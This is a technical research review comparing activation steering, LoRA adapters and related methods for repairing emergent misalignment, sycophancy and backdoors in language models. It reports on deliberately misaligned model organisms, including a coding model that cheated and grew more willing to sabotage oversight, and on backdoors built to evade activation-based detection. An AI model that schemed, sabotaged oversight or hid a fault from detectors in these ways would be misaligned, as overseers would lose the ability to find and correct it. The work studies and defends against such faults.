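| Bad medical advice alone | about 60% | about 40% |
| Diluted 1:12 with good advice in other fields | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

A small adapter can therefore give a model only the narrow fault, but ordinary training doesn't produce that result. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training on the medical examples, the narrow models became broadly misaligned again.

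They offer two reasons. The broad solution is more efficient, achieving a lower loss on the medical examples with a smaller weight change. It is also more stable, since the narrow solution's loss rose faster when they mixed random noise into the trained weights.

A model trained to be bad at everything fits medical examples better than one trained on medicine alone, which seems odd. The researchers hypothesize that this is because the narrow model has to classify each question as medical or not. A question about jaw pain, for instance, might be dental. The loss for an answer is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives it, so a few confident mistakes add a lot to the loss.

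Suppose the broad model gives every bad answer in the training data a probability of 0.9, for an average loss of 0.105. The narrow model correctly classifies 95% of the questions as medical, and gives the bad answer a probability of 0.95 on those and 0.05 on the rest. Its average probability is slightly higher, at 0.905, but training would favour the broad model because the narrow model's average loss is also higher, at 0.199.

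The size of a weight change also does not reliably predict how much it affects behaviour. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger weight change than the broad ones, but the broad ones moved the model's output probabilities about twice as far from the original, on both medical and general questions.

This strengthens the case for including users who are right in the repair's training data, because without them the model could learn to contradict every user, right or wrong.

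A model can have the same problem even when it scores low on misalignment tests. With a weaker KL penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers to general questions but became misaligned when the researchers scaled up the adapter. These models had learned the broad direction, but just too weakly for it to show in their answers at the original scale. Scaling a repair adapter up a little and testing for over-correction is a way to check for this that takes little compute.

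Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective generalization*, compared seven ways to stop the effects of training from spreading in unwanted directions. Including some examples of good behaviour in the training mix was not enough, and a simple KL penalty did better than more sophisticated methods. But the team consistently found a trade-off between learning the new task and staying aligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning-rate schedules, and none improved broad alignment while keeping the training loss as low.

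A defence could also appear to work because it stops the model from learning anything. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, therefore test whether a defence prevents broad misalignment, keeps the text coherent, and still lets the model learn the narrow behaviour and harmless tasks.

### Steering a feature or retraining

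Wang and colleagues tried both kinds of repair on GPT-4o. To find a direction to steer, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features chosen from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the residual stream, and many have a recognisable meaning. Their dictionary had 2.1 million features, and they searched it in three steps:

1. Run the original and misaligned models on the test prompts and find the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning.
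2. Add each feature's direction to the original model to see whether it causes misalignment, and subtract it from the misaligned models to see whether it suppresses it.
3. Keep the features with the strongest effects when at most 10% of answers are incoherent.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls the most influential feature the "toxic persona" because it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Subtracting it almost completely suppressed misalignment in the insecure-code model, but not in the model trained on bad legal advice. The paper also says that steering with one vector can feel like a "blunt instrument", since answers sometimes become incoherent or stop abruptly.

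Retraining the insecure-code model on correct examples was very quick. These are its misalignment scores during training, with four examples per step:

| Steps | Retrained on secure code | Retrained on correct health advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 5.7% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 35 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Retraining on health advice removed nearly all the broad misalignment, even though the advice had nothing to do with code, but the model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on unrelated data can therefore suppress the broad misalignment while leaving more of the narrow fault than retraining on related data does. Some other bad behaviours had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

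The comparison overstates how well both methods work, because it used the insecure-code model, which was the least misaligned of the group. The models trained on wrong advice would be a harder test of retraining.

A model organism made with an adapter can also be repaired trivially by deleting the adapter. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) avoids this by merging the faulty adapter into the model's weights and training a new one on good examples. This is closer to a developer's situation, where the fault isn't in a separate adapter that can be removed.

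In *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, OpenAI later searched for features whose activity had fallen after the harmful training. Adding back any of several such features re-aligned the misaligned models. Many of the most effective ones caused little misalignment when subtracted from the original model, so a direction that repairs a fault need not be the one that caused it.

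### Copying activations from the original model

With an organism, researchers can also run the sound and faulty models side by side and copy activations from one to the other. A small experiment did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a version fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. It divided the model into 1,008 units, made up of 784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP neurons, and searched for a small set of units to copy:

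1. Rank the units by how much the adapter changed them, and take the top 200.
2. Copy each unit's activation from the sound model into the faulty one, and measure how far the answers to multiple-choice medical questions move towards safety.
3. Keep the units that clearly stand out, and check each against ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, to make sure that it doesn't just damage the model.
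4. Add the surviving units one at a time, retaining each only if the medical score improves and the science score holds.

The search ended with 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19. A language model that didn't know which repair had produced which answer then judged the replies to 36 new medical questions:

| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
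| Faulty model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Activations copied at 17 heads | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Instruction to be safe | 10 | 3 | 23 |
| One crosscoder feature | 1 | 4 | 31 |

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once to find features that differ between them. Here it found no feature specific to the faulty model, and the closest candidate mostly responded to chat formatting.

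With only 36 questions, the difference between 27 and 23 safe answers could easily be chance, but the difference between one and nine unsafe answers probably isn't. Putting three good answers in the prompt worked surprisingly well for a method that needs no access to the model's weights or activations, so it is worth trying before anything more complicated.

Copying is a generous test of what these 17 heads can do because it supplies fresh activations from a sound model for each prompt. A constant steering vector can't do that, so copying is a poor guide to what steering could achieve there. Copying also requires both models in memory, and someone who has the sound model could use it instead, unless the fine-tuning had also taught the faulty model something worth keeping.

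The choice of heads seems to matter. On the multiple-choice test, copying the chosen units moved the score 8.0 logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) towards safe answers, while copying 17 random units moved it 1.5. But the chosen units also moved the science score by 4.3, compared with 0.2 for the random ones, so part of the improvement may have been a general push towards correct answers.

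The units that the adapter changed most were not the ones whose repair helped most (rank correlation −0.167), so knowing where training changed the weights did not show where to intervene. Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with stored facts.

The method also worked on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where copying raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original model. At first it had almost no effect, because the limit on changes to the science score had been set for Qwen and was too strict for Llama. Both tests used only one training run per model, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

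Multiple-choice scores overstated the effect of adding the faulty model's direction to the sound model. The margin in favour of safe answers fell from 25.1 to −0.2, while a random direction of the same size left it at 19.9, which suggested that the faulty model's direction had installed the fault. But in 15 written answers, the steered model gave only two unsafe ones, and the model with the random direction gave one.

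### Steering towards honesty

The broadest test of steering on these model organisms used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Researchers wrote 50 scenarios, had the model respond to each under an honest and a malicious system prompt, and averaged the activations over each response. They then trained a simple classifier to separate the two sets, which gave them a direction v for honesty and a boundary between honest and dishonest activations.

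They compared three rules for applying the vector v. A fixed rule adds the same amount of v to every token. A target rule changes only tokens on the dishonest side of the boundary, moving them to a chosen point on the honest side. A mirror rule also leaves tokens on the honest side unchanged, but moves the others in proportion to their distance from the boundary, so a token just across it hardly changes. The last two rules give steering an input-dependent gate like the one in an adapter.

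The organism was a copy of the model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The researchers tested its honesty on MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it believes:

| Model | Honesty on MASK | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3% | 0.0% |
| After risky financial advice | 46.2% | 40.7% |
| Steered with the target rule | 79.4% | 24.2% |
| Steered with the mirror rule | 74.6% | 20.8% |

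Honesty rose well above its original level, but at least half of the misaligned answers remained. The repair seems to have increased honesty separately rather than reversed the damage, especially since the target rule also raised the original model's MASK score, from 53.6% to 81.2% in the main experiment. Greater honesty need not remove the misaligned answers, because a model can give terrible financial advice while stating its real beliefs.

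The vector came from the original model and still worked after the harmful fine-tuning, which suggests developers could prepare a correction in advance. It was also tested on AuditBench, a set of models trained to have a quirk and deny it. An investigator agent found 83–91% of the quirks with this vector, compared with 42–44% without steering.

Two of the rules made ordinary answers much worse. On AlpacaEval, which compares open-ended answers, a steered model that is as good as the original wins half the time. When steered at the strengths chosen for honesty, the original Llama won about 9% of comparisons under both the fixed and target rules, and 42% under the mirror rule. The best honesty result in the table therefore comes from a rule that makes the model much worse at ordinary answers. Many ordinary tokens fell on the dishonest side of the boundary, so the target rule moved them a long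 way unnecessarily, while the mirror rule barely moved those close to the boundary.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is harder to repair because the fault appears only with a trigger. One well-known kind of model organism, the sleeper agent, behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input and then, for example, writes code with security holes. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has no failing examples from which to compute a steering vector or train an adapter.

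Qin, Hua and colleagues studied a slightly easier case, in which the developer knows the bad action but not what triggers it. They trained steering vectors to make the model perform the action without the trigger, then compared the vectors with sparse-autoencoder features to work out what the trigger might be. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A vector can produce the bad action without activating whatever the real trigger activates, so even if adding a vector causes the fault, that is weak evidence that subtracting it would remove the fault.

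A backdoor can also be designed to resist this kind of search. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* includes adversarial backdoors, trained so that the model's activations on triggered prompts match those of a clean model. The activations can't match all the way to the output, or the model would behave normally. But wherever they match, the difference between triggered and clean activations is close to zero and provides no useful steering direction.

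Some reported repairs may also be illusory, because the usual measure, attack success rate, counts how often the model still produces one exact output. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* reproduced published results for ablation and steering on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, and points out that if the backdoor makes the model write "I am sorry", a model that now writes "We are sorry" counts as repaired. Any test of a backdoor repair should therefore judge the meaning of the answer. It should also check normal inputs and include random directions of equal size as a control, since any large enough disturbance can stop a model from producing one exact sentence.

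### Steering while the model trains

Steering can also prevent a fault from forming. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced preventative steering in *Persona Vectors*. Surprisingly, it adds the unwanted trait during training:

1. Compute a steering vector v for the trait, such as sycophancy.
2. Fine-tune the model on the new data, adding αv to the residual stream on every forward pass.
3. After training, stop adding the vector.

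Suppose the new data would normally push the model 3 units towards sycophancy, because sycophantic answers fit the data better. If the steering vector already supplies those 3 units, changing the weights to add them wouldn't improve the fit. Removing the vector then returns the model to roughly where it began. If the vector supplies only 2 units, training may still add the other one. Real training is less tidy, since the data can push the model in directions the vector doesn't cover.

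A Hacker News commenter, ec109685, explains why this differs from training against a detector. The vector stays fixed and training minimises only the ordinary loss, so nothing rewards the model for hiding the trait from a measurement. As the commenter reads the paper, traits stayed near their original levels and MMLU accuracy was roughly flat. Steering one layer didn't always remove the trait, and steering all layers worked better without reducing accuracy.

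Steering against the trait after training harms the model's other abilities more than preventative steering does. Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that it also suppressed the trait, but large steering strengths reduced MMLU accuracy. This is probably because run-time steering disturbs every answer the finished model gives. Preventative steering is applied only during training, and the weights adapt to it.

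Concept ablation fine-tuning, from Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), removes the unwanted direction during training instead of adding it:

1. Find candidate directions, either from the main differences between the activations of the original and fine-tuned models or from sparse-autoencoder features.
2. Read the text that activates each direction most, and select those that represent unwanted concepts.
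3. Fine-tune the original model again, replacing each activation h at the chosen layers with h − VVᵀh, where the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the unwanted concepts.
4. After training, run the model without the removal.

Training can't reduce the loss by strengthening the removed directions, because the later layers can't read them, so it has to fit the data another way. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues report a tenfold reduction in misaligned responses on the emergent misalignment task, with no drop in performance on the training task, though other abilities could still have declined.

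Both methods require someone to identify the unwanted direction before the final training run. The KL penalty doesn't, but it needs examples of the behaviour that should stay the same. None of the three repairs a finished model without further training, but they could make a repair adapter safer. For example, a developer training a model to disagree with users who are wrong could compute a vector for contradicting everyone and add it during training, which should make the adapter less likely to learn that habit.

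### Planted faults and ordinary ones

A fault planted by a small adapter may be easier to find and remove than one acquired in ordinary training. Narrow fine-tuning leaves strong traces in a model's activations, even on the first few tokens of random text, and adding those traces back to the model makes it write text that resembles the fine-tuning data. A long and varied training run might not leave such clear traces. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* raises the same doubt about its own detector, which uses a sleeper agent's activations to predict when it will misbehave. The paper suggests that the signal may be clear partly because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor, and leaves open whether naturally deceptive models would produce such a signal.

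The original weights also stay frozen when the fault is trained into an adapter, so the model still contains the sound behaviour and a repair only has to restore it. But a model that has been sycophantic since it was first trained as an assistant may have no earlier sound version to recover.

Wang and colleagues, however, produced emergent misalignment in the reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning, which is closer to how companies train their models than fine-tuning on wrong answers is. They also examined a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but it was more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, and the toxic-persona feature was more active in it than before it learned to cheat. Features found in models given a fault on purpose can therefore reveal something about less artificial faults, although the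 two kinds of fault looked different here.

The repair results suggest that planted faults are much easier to fix than natural ones. About 120 examples of secure code reduced GPT-4o's planted misalignment from 17.7% to 0.1%, while Zhang and colleagues' much larger effort left most of Qwen's sycophancy in place on an outside benchmark. The models, tests and training methods all differed, so we can't attribute the gap to the fault's origin alone. A fairer test would plant sycophancy in a model that has little of it, match its severity to that of a naturally sycophantic model, and give both the same repair.

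## Direct comparisons on the same task and data

Repairs from separate projects are hard to rank because the models, faults and tests differ. A fair ranking requires building both kinds of correction from the same examples and scoring them with the same tests, and two studies come close to this. In one, LoRA clearly beats a plain steering vector. In the other, the winner depends on the task and on how many examples LoRA gets.

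### AxBench's task and scoring

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, established the format for these comparisons. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as testing steering, prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, each of which the model must work into its answers to ordinary instructions. For example, if the concept were sailing and the instruction asked for a soup recipe, a good answer would give a recipe that also mentions sailing.

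A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2: C for how clearly the concept appears, I for how relevant the answer is to the instruction, and F for fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. For example, a fluent soup recipe that mentions sailing throughout (C = 2, F = 2) but only loosely answers the request (I = 1) gets 1.5. A fluent essay on sailing that ignores the request for a soup recipe (I = 0) gets 0.

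In AxBench's own check, the judge's scores correlated with human ratings about as well (0.58) as the human ratings correlated with one another (0.57). Both correlations are only moderate, and the check used five raters and 30 answers each, so small differences in the judge's scores are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

AxBench reports in its subtitle that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. It measures side effects only by relevance and fluency, so a correction could ruin a model's arithmetic without receiving a lower score.

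### SteerScope

Yang, Jiang and colleagues built SteerScope and tested 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it. For each concept, another model wrote 72 pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without. The researchers trained rank-4 LoRA adapters in four layers, using only the answers that contained the concept. Most of the steering methods acted on the residual stream at layer 20. Full fine-tuning needed so much compute that the researchers ran it for only 20 concepts.

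SteerScope has 15 metrics. One is the concept score C, and eleven cover side effects: relevance, fluency, exam questions, language understanding, easy mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, two measures of social bias, compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones. The other three measure whether the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data.

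The composite side effect is the average loss on the eleven side-effect metrics, each divided by its range:

loss on metric j = (score before − score after) / range of metric j

composite = (loss 1 + ... + loss 11) / 11

For metrics where lower is better, the subtraction is reversed. A composite of 0.10 means the model lost, on average, a tenth of each metric's range. The average can hide the severe loss of one ability. If MMLU accuracy fell from 70% to 15% and nothing else changed, the composite would be only 0.05.

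The main finding is that every steering method with a stronger effect than prompting also had larger side effects. In the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a short instruction for each concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request. The most effective steering method, A-PSR, trains a steering vector at every layer, with a strength that depends on the activation. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger, with composites of 0.11 and 0.12.

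Someone who wants the strongest effect may still choose A-PSR and accept its damage, but the result for prompting doesn't depend much on how the eleven metrics are weighted. Yang, Jiang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any other method beat prompting on both counts. When every set of weights was equally likely, no method did in at least 99.8% of draws. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, no method did in 89% of draws for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. The check included LoRA and full fine-tuning, so they rarely beat prompting on both counts either.

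LoRA's position is easiest to see in the results for English prompts. These are changes from the unmodified model, on scales that run from 0 to 2:

| Method | Overall gain, 2B | Overall gain, 9B | Relevance lost, 2B | Relevance lost, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.84 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 0.95 | 1.18 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
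| Difference of means | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Vector from shuffled labels | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

LoRA ranked fourth of the 23 methods by overall gain in the smaller model and ninth in the larger. Full fine-tuning ranked just below it in both models and reduced relevance much more, although its figures are based on only 13 and 15 concepts.

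LoRA outperformed the difference of means. Its gain was more than three times as large in the smaller model and twice as large in the bigger one, and it did less harm to fluency. But it did worse than A-PSR. In the larger model, the two methods reduced relevance and fluency by about the same amount, but A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.41 and LoRA by only 0.82. Even within one benchmark, then, whether LoRA beats steering depends on the steering method. A-PSR uses a trained vector whose strength varies with the input, which makes it much more like an adapter than like an average of activations.

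Feng and colleagues' method, which steers individual activation values, did no better here than a steering vector computed from shuffled labels. It had previously raised Llama's score on yes-or-no questions by a few points, but that task is very different from getting a model to mention sailing in a recipe.

### Other languages and smaller training sets

To test unfamiliar prompts, Yang, Jiang and colleagues gave the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, after training in English. They report how much of the English gain survived:

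retention = average overall gain in the four other languages / overall gain in English

LoRA kept 92% of its gain in the smaller model and 94% in the larger one. Prompting kept 100% and 95%, full fine-tuning kept 68% and 83%, and the difference of means kept 46% and 88%.

Those percentages understate LoRA's risks. The methods usually still inserted the concept in other languages, but their side effects grew. In the smaller model, 11 of the 13 methods with a usable effect lost more relevance in the other languages than in English, and nine lost more fluency. In the larger model, LoRA's loss of relevance rose from 0.19 in English to 0.51 in the other languages, because it kept inserting the concept but answered the question less well. Prompting's loss rose from 0.04 to 0.08. A correction that behaved like this would still take effect in a new setting but do more harm there.

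SteerScope also reran the training with 6, 12, 36 and 72 labelled answers per concept instead of the full 144. The difference of means kept a large share of its full effect with only a few examples, while LoRA and A-PSR needed more. A large share of a small effect isn't worth much, though, so the absolute gains are more useful. A separate test with 24 labelled answers gives them:

| Method | Overall gain, 2B | Overall gain, 9B |
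|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.79 | 1.06 |
| A-PSR | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| LoRA | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Difference of means | 0.03 | 0.21 |

With this little data, LoRA still beat the difference of means in the smaller model but lost to it in the larger one. It isn't obvious why a larger model should need more examples. The adapter's settings may explain the result, since its learning rate was more than five times as high in the larger model.

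The choice of examples also affected the results, more so for LoRA. Across five random sets of 24 examples in the smaller model, LoRA's gain on a given concept had a standard deviation of 0.10, compared with 0.04 for the difference of means.

### CLAS: a steering vector with a trained gate

Ten examples may be all that a developer has for a rare fault. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, compared LoRA and steering with that many. Their own method, CLAS, is a steering vector whose strength depends on the activation:

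h' = h + (c·h + c₀)d

Here d is an ordinary steering vector and stays fixed. Gradient descent trains only the list c and the number c₀, which together set the strength. In the notation for rank-1 adapters, d corresponds to b and c to a. CLAS is therefore close to a rank-1 adapter whose output direction is chosen in advance, except that c acts on the residual stream rather than on the input to a weight matrix.

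Comparing CLAS with fixed-strength steering along the same direction d shows what the gate adds, and comparing it with a rank-1 LoRA shows roughly what happens when training also chooses the direction.

Hsu and colleagues used four instruction-tuned models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 11 tasks, such as writing in ornate vocabulary or reasoning step by step when told to give only the answer. The rank-1 LoRA adapters changed the last MLP matrix in every block, and steering acted after every block. LoRA and CLAS were trained on ten prompts with model answers, and the strength of fixed steering was chosen using the same prompts. Each task's test had 50 new prompts.

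The methods didn't all use quite the same data. Each steering vector came from a further 50 to 200 prompts that weren't used for LoRA, labelled only for whether they had the concept. Such labels are much easier to collect than model answers.

Averaged over the four models, the scores on six of the tasks were:

| Task | LoRA | Fixed steering | CLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give an answer once when told to repeat it | 96.8% | 58.5% | 93.8% |
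| Translate into Chinese and French unprompted | 87.3% | 43.3% | 65.0% |
| Reason step by step | 77.0% | 42.0% | 76.0% |
| Rewrite a bad review as a good one | 87.3% | 86.0% | 87.5% |
| Use ornate vocabulary | 36.5% | 81.8% | 77.0% |
| Answer harmful requests | 1.3% | 62.0% | 80.3% |

A fixed vector was enough for tone and style, and it did far better than LoRA on ornate vocabulary. It did badly when the model had to carry out a procedure, such as working through a problem, but the gate made up much or all of the difference.

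LoRA's near-zero score on harmful requests probably comes from the training data. The ten training answers contained only the opening words of a compliant reply, so an adapter that copied them perfectly would learn to start an answer and then stop. The steering vector avoided this problem because it came from prompts, not from those truncated answers. The same LoRA adapters also lowered the average score over all 11 tasks by 45 to 67 points.

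Including that one task in the average reverses the ranking on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Without it, LoRA scores 77.9% and fixed steering scores 75.1%. Including it lowers LoRA to 71.0% and fixed steering to 74.4%, which puts steering ahead.

More examples helped LoRA a great deal at first. These are averages over all 11 tasks:

| Examples | Method | Qwen 7B | Llama 70B | Llama 8B | Llama 1B |
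|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Fixed steering | 65.1% | 74.4% | 73.8% | 51.3% |
| 10 | LoRA | 71.7% | 71.0% | 75.5% | 56.8% |
| 10 | CLAS | 86.5% | 88.0% | 83.6% | 58.9% |
| 100 | LoRA | 87.7% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 75.5% |
| 100 | CLAS | 88.6% | 90.8% | 82.7% | 68.5% |
| 450 | LoRA | 86.6% | 87.4% | 82.1% | 68.7% |
| 450 | CLAS | 89.5% | 90.1% | 86.4% | 69.6% |

With 100 examples, LoRA beat CLAS on two models and came within about a point on the other two. Its results got worse on all four models when the number of examples rose to 450. More data shouldn't hurt a well-tuned adapter, so the decline probably came from Hsu and colleagues using the same learning rate and number of passes throughout. They did try the higher ranks 4 and 8 with ten examples, but found no consistent improvement.

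The side effects depended on the behavior being trained. When Hsu and colleagues trained a model to reason step by step, LoRA changed its average score over the 11 tasks by between −5.1 and +0.6 points, while fixed steering lowered it by up to 14.3. When they trained it to refuse toxic requests, LoRA lowered the score by 7 to 34 points and fixed steering by at most 12. After the refusal training, the LoRA models did far worse at summarizing ordinary posts. Ten examples were evidently too few to teach the adapter what to refuse, although a few of those posts may have warranted refusal.

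#### How much the direction matters

Hsu and colleagues also replaced the steering vector with a random direction. Random directions hardly worked at a fixed strength, but with a trained gate they matched the real steering vectors on six of the 11 tasks. On Qwen, a random direction with a trained gate averaged 72.4%, more than a real steering vector at fixed strength (65.1%). On Llama 8B, the random direction with a trained gate averaged 63.1%, less than the real vector at fixed strength (73.8%).

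So training can produce useful behaviour from a nearly arbitrary direction if it can adjust when and how strongly to apply it. LoRA's own directions were almost perpendicular to the steering vectors, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.01 and 0.05, although the two methods often produced similar behaviour.

One practical argument for the steering vector is that it can also serve as a detector. A simple classifier using only the activation's component along the vector recognized the concept 93–97% of the time, averaged over the layers. With LoRA's directions, the rate was 70–74%, barely better than with random ones. A developer could use the vector to check whether the fault is coming back after a repair.

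Another kind of gate, DSAS, trains a classifier to decide whether the current input needs steering. It scored about the same as fixed steering. But every test prompt in these tasks called for the new behaviour, so the gate couldn't help by turning steering off, which would be its main use on the helium fault.

### Better steering without more training

A comparison is only as good as its steering baseline, and plain vectors are easy to improve. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, study vectors added to the attention queries. Adding λr to a query changes the score for its match with token j's key, k_j, by

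δ_j = λ(r·k_j)/√d

where d is the number of entries in a key. A softmax then turns the scores into shares of attention. If steering raises every token's score by 2, the shares stay the same. If it raises an irrelevant token by 2 and leaves "helium" alone, the irrelevant token's attention relative to "helium" grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

Luo and colleagues found that, in contexts of about 250 tokens, attention heads gave 80% of their attention to fewer than 30 tokens. Steering moved attention from those tokens to the rest, and stronger steering moved more of it. This may be why steered models get worse at reasoning and at finding information in a text.

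Blocking every change in attention doesn't work, because changing attention is how a query vector steers. When Luo and colleagues removed the directions behind just 20% of the variation in the keys, most of the steering effect disappeared. Their method, SKOP, is more selective:

1. Run the model on ordinary tasks and record which tokens each head relies on.
2. Find the directions that separate the keys of those tokens from the keys of the others.
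3. Remove only those directions from the steering vector, and only in the heads most at risk.

SKOP reportedly kept over 95% of the steering effect and cut the loss of other abilities by a factor of five to seven. Most of the damage in that setting was therefore avoidable with little weakening of the correction. If an experiment compares LoRA with an unmodified query vector, readers could easily mistake a fault in one version of steering for a fault in steering itself.

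### Turning a vector into weight edits

Sun and colleagues go a step further and move the steering vector into the weights. Their method, Steer2Edit, gives each attention head and MLP neuron its own rank-1 change:

ΔW = λuk^T

The change should affect only the target behaviour, so u has to point along the steering vector v. It should also be largest on the inputs for which the component already writes most strongly along v, so k has to be proportional to Wᵀv.

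The strength λ depends on g, the cosine similarity between v and the component's output for its average input:

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

The constants ρ and α set the overall size of the edits and how many components they change. With ρ = 0.4 and α = 0.5, a head with g = 0.5 gets a strength of 1.5 and a head with g = −0.3 gets −0.5. A head with g = 0.1 falls below the threshold of 0.2, so it is not edited. The method thus strengthens components that promote the behaviour, weakens those that oppose it, and leaves the rest unchanged.

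Sun and colleagues report that Steer2Edit beat the best steering baseline by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning when the methods performed equally on other tasks. The edited model, like one with a merged LoRA adapter, needs no extra computation when it runs.

These gains probably come from spreading the correction over the components that produce the behaviour and leaving the others alone. They can't come from a trained gate, because Steer2Edit has no training. Its k is the same Wᵀv as in direction removal, so on the helium fault k would respond to agreement whether or not the user is right. Steer2Edit could still treat mistaken and correct users differently if separate heads handled their suggestions, but the method doesn't look for such heads.

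### Subtracting two fine-tunes

Contrastive weight steering applies the logic of contrastive prompts to training. A developer fine-tunes one copy of the model to show the wanted behaviour and another to show its opposite, then subtracts one weight change from the other:

D = ΔW_wanted − ΔW_opposite

W' = W + cD

For the helium fault, one copy would learn to keep its answer and the other to give it up. Both would also learn things unrelated to sycophancy, such as the length and format of the training answers, but much of this cancels in the subtraction. The developer can adjust the strength c after training, as with a steering strength. If each copy has a rank-4 adapter on a matrix, D can have a rank of up to 8.

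D might generalize further than a steering vector because it can act in many layers and respond to the input. A difference of means reflects only how the activations differed at one place on the example prompts. If a new kind of pressure, such as "Are you sure?", affected the answer through a different mechanism, D might still change that mechanism, while the vector might not.

However, wider generalization isn't always good in a narrow repair, so the training prompts still need to include users who are right. If both copies learn to agree with these users, the subtraction also cancels most of that behaviour.

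### Why the rankings disagree

The amount of data partly explains these results. LoRA has to learn both a direction and when to apply it, and ten examples are often too few for that. A difference of means only takes averages, so its direction stabilizes after a few examples, but adding more won't correct a bad direction.

SteerScope also applied LoRA to four layers but most steering methods to only one. Yang, Jiang and colleagues chose layer 20 in both models to match earlier work, but it is unlikely to be the best layer in both, since it is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger. In the smaller model, a version of A-PSR confined to layer 20 gained 0.32 overall, compared with 0.95 for the version applied at every layer. This gap is larger than the one between LoRA and A-PSR, so placement may explain part of the apparent difference between methods.

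The method used to choose the steering strength can determine whether steering beats LoRA. Hsu and colleagues chose a fixed strength in two ways, using the same vectors and the same ten prompts. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, steering reached 74.4% when they tried 20 strengths and scored the answers, but 47.6% when they set the strength by gradient descent. LoRA reached 71.0%.

SteerScope's setup, by contrast, favors steering. It tested many of its steering methods at 14 strengths and picked the best strength using the same prompts it used for scoring. It tested LoRA at only one strength, although developers can scale a trained adapter just as easily. Scaling the LoRA adapter down might have kept most of the concept and lost less relevance.

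The task, such as getting sailing into a recipe, is also almost the opposite of repairing a narrow failure. The concept is supposed to appear in every answer, so there are no prompts where the change should have no effect, and a selective method has no advantage. The training answers may even teach irrelevance. The instruction for writing them was to include the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent", so an adapter that imitated them closely would lose relevance points.

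Prompting also has an advantage on such tasks, because a model that follows instructions can follow one more. In Hsu and colleagues' results, asking Qwen directly for the behaviour averaged 86.8% on the ten tasks other than harmful requests, about the same as CLAS (86.3%). Prompting is less suited to faults that persist despite instructions. Zhang and colleagues' adapter, for example, reduced Qwen's sycophancy far more than examples in the prompt did.

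One of Hsu and colleagues' smaller tests does include text that should stay the same. The model had to return a negative version of a document, a positive version, and an exact copy. CLAS steered the two rewritten versions in opposite directions and left the copy almost perfect. A fixed steering strength couldn't do this because it would push both versions in the same direction. Of the tests in these studies, this one comes closest to correcting a model on hydrogen while leaving helium alone, but it didn't include LoRA.

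### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments puts a localized adapter against a well-tuned steering vector at the same site on a real failure. For the helium fault in Llama-3.1-8B, a developer could run one at a single MLP down matrix, with four corrections that all add something to that matrix's output:

| Correction | Direction | Amount | Numbers to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Average of activations | Same for every input | None, only a strength to choose |
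| Trained vector | Trained | Same for every input | 4,096 |
| Gated vector | Average of activations | Trained to vary with the input | 14,336 |
| Rank-1 adapter | Trained | Trained to vary with the input | 18,432 |

All four would use the same examples, including some in which the user is right, and the same number of trial strengths. The test should also include a plain instruction to stand by correct answers, since prompting did well elsewhere.

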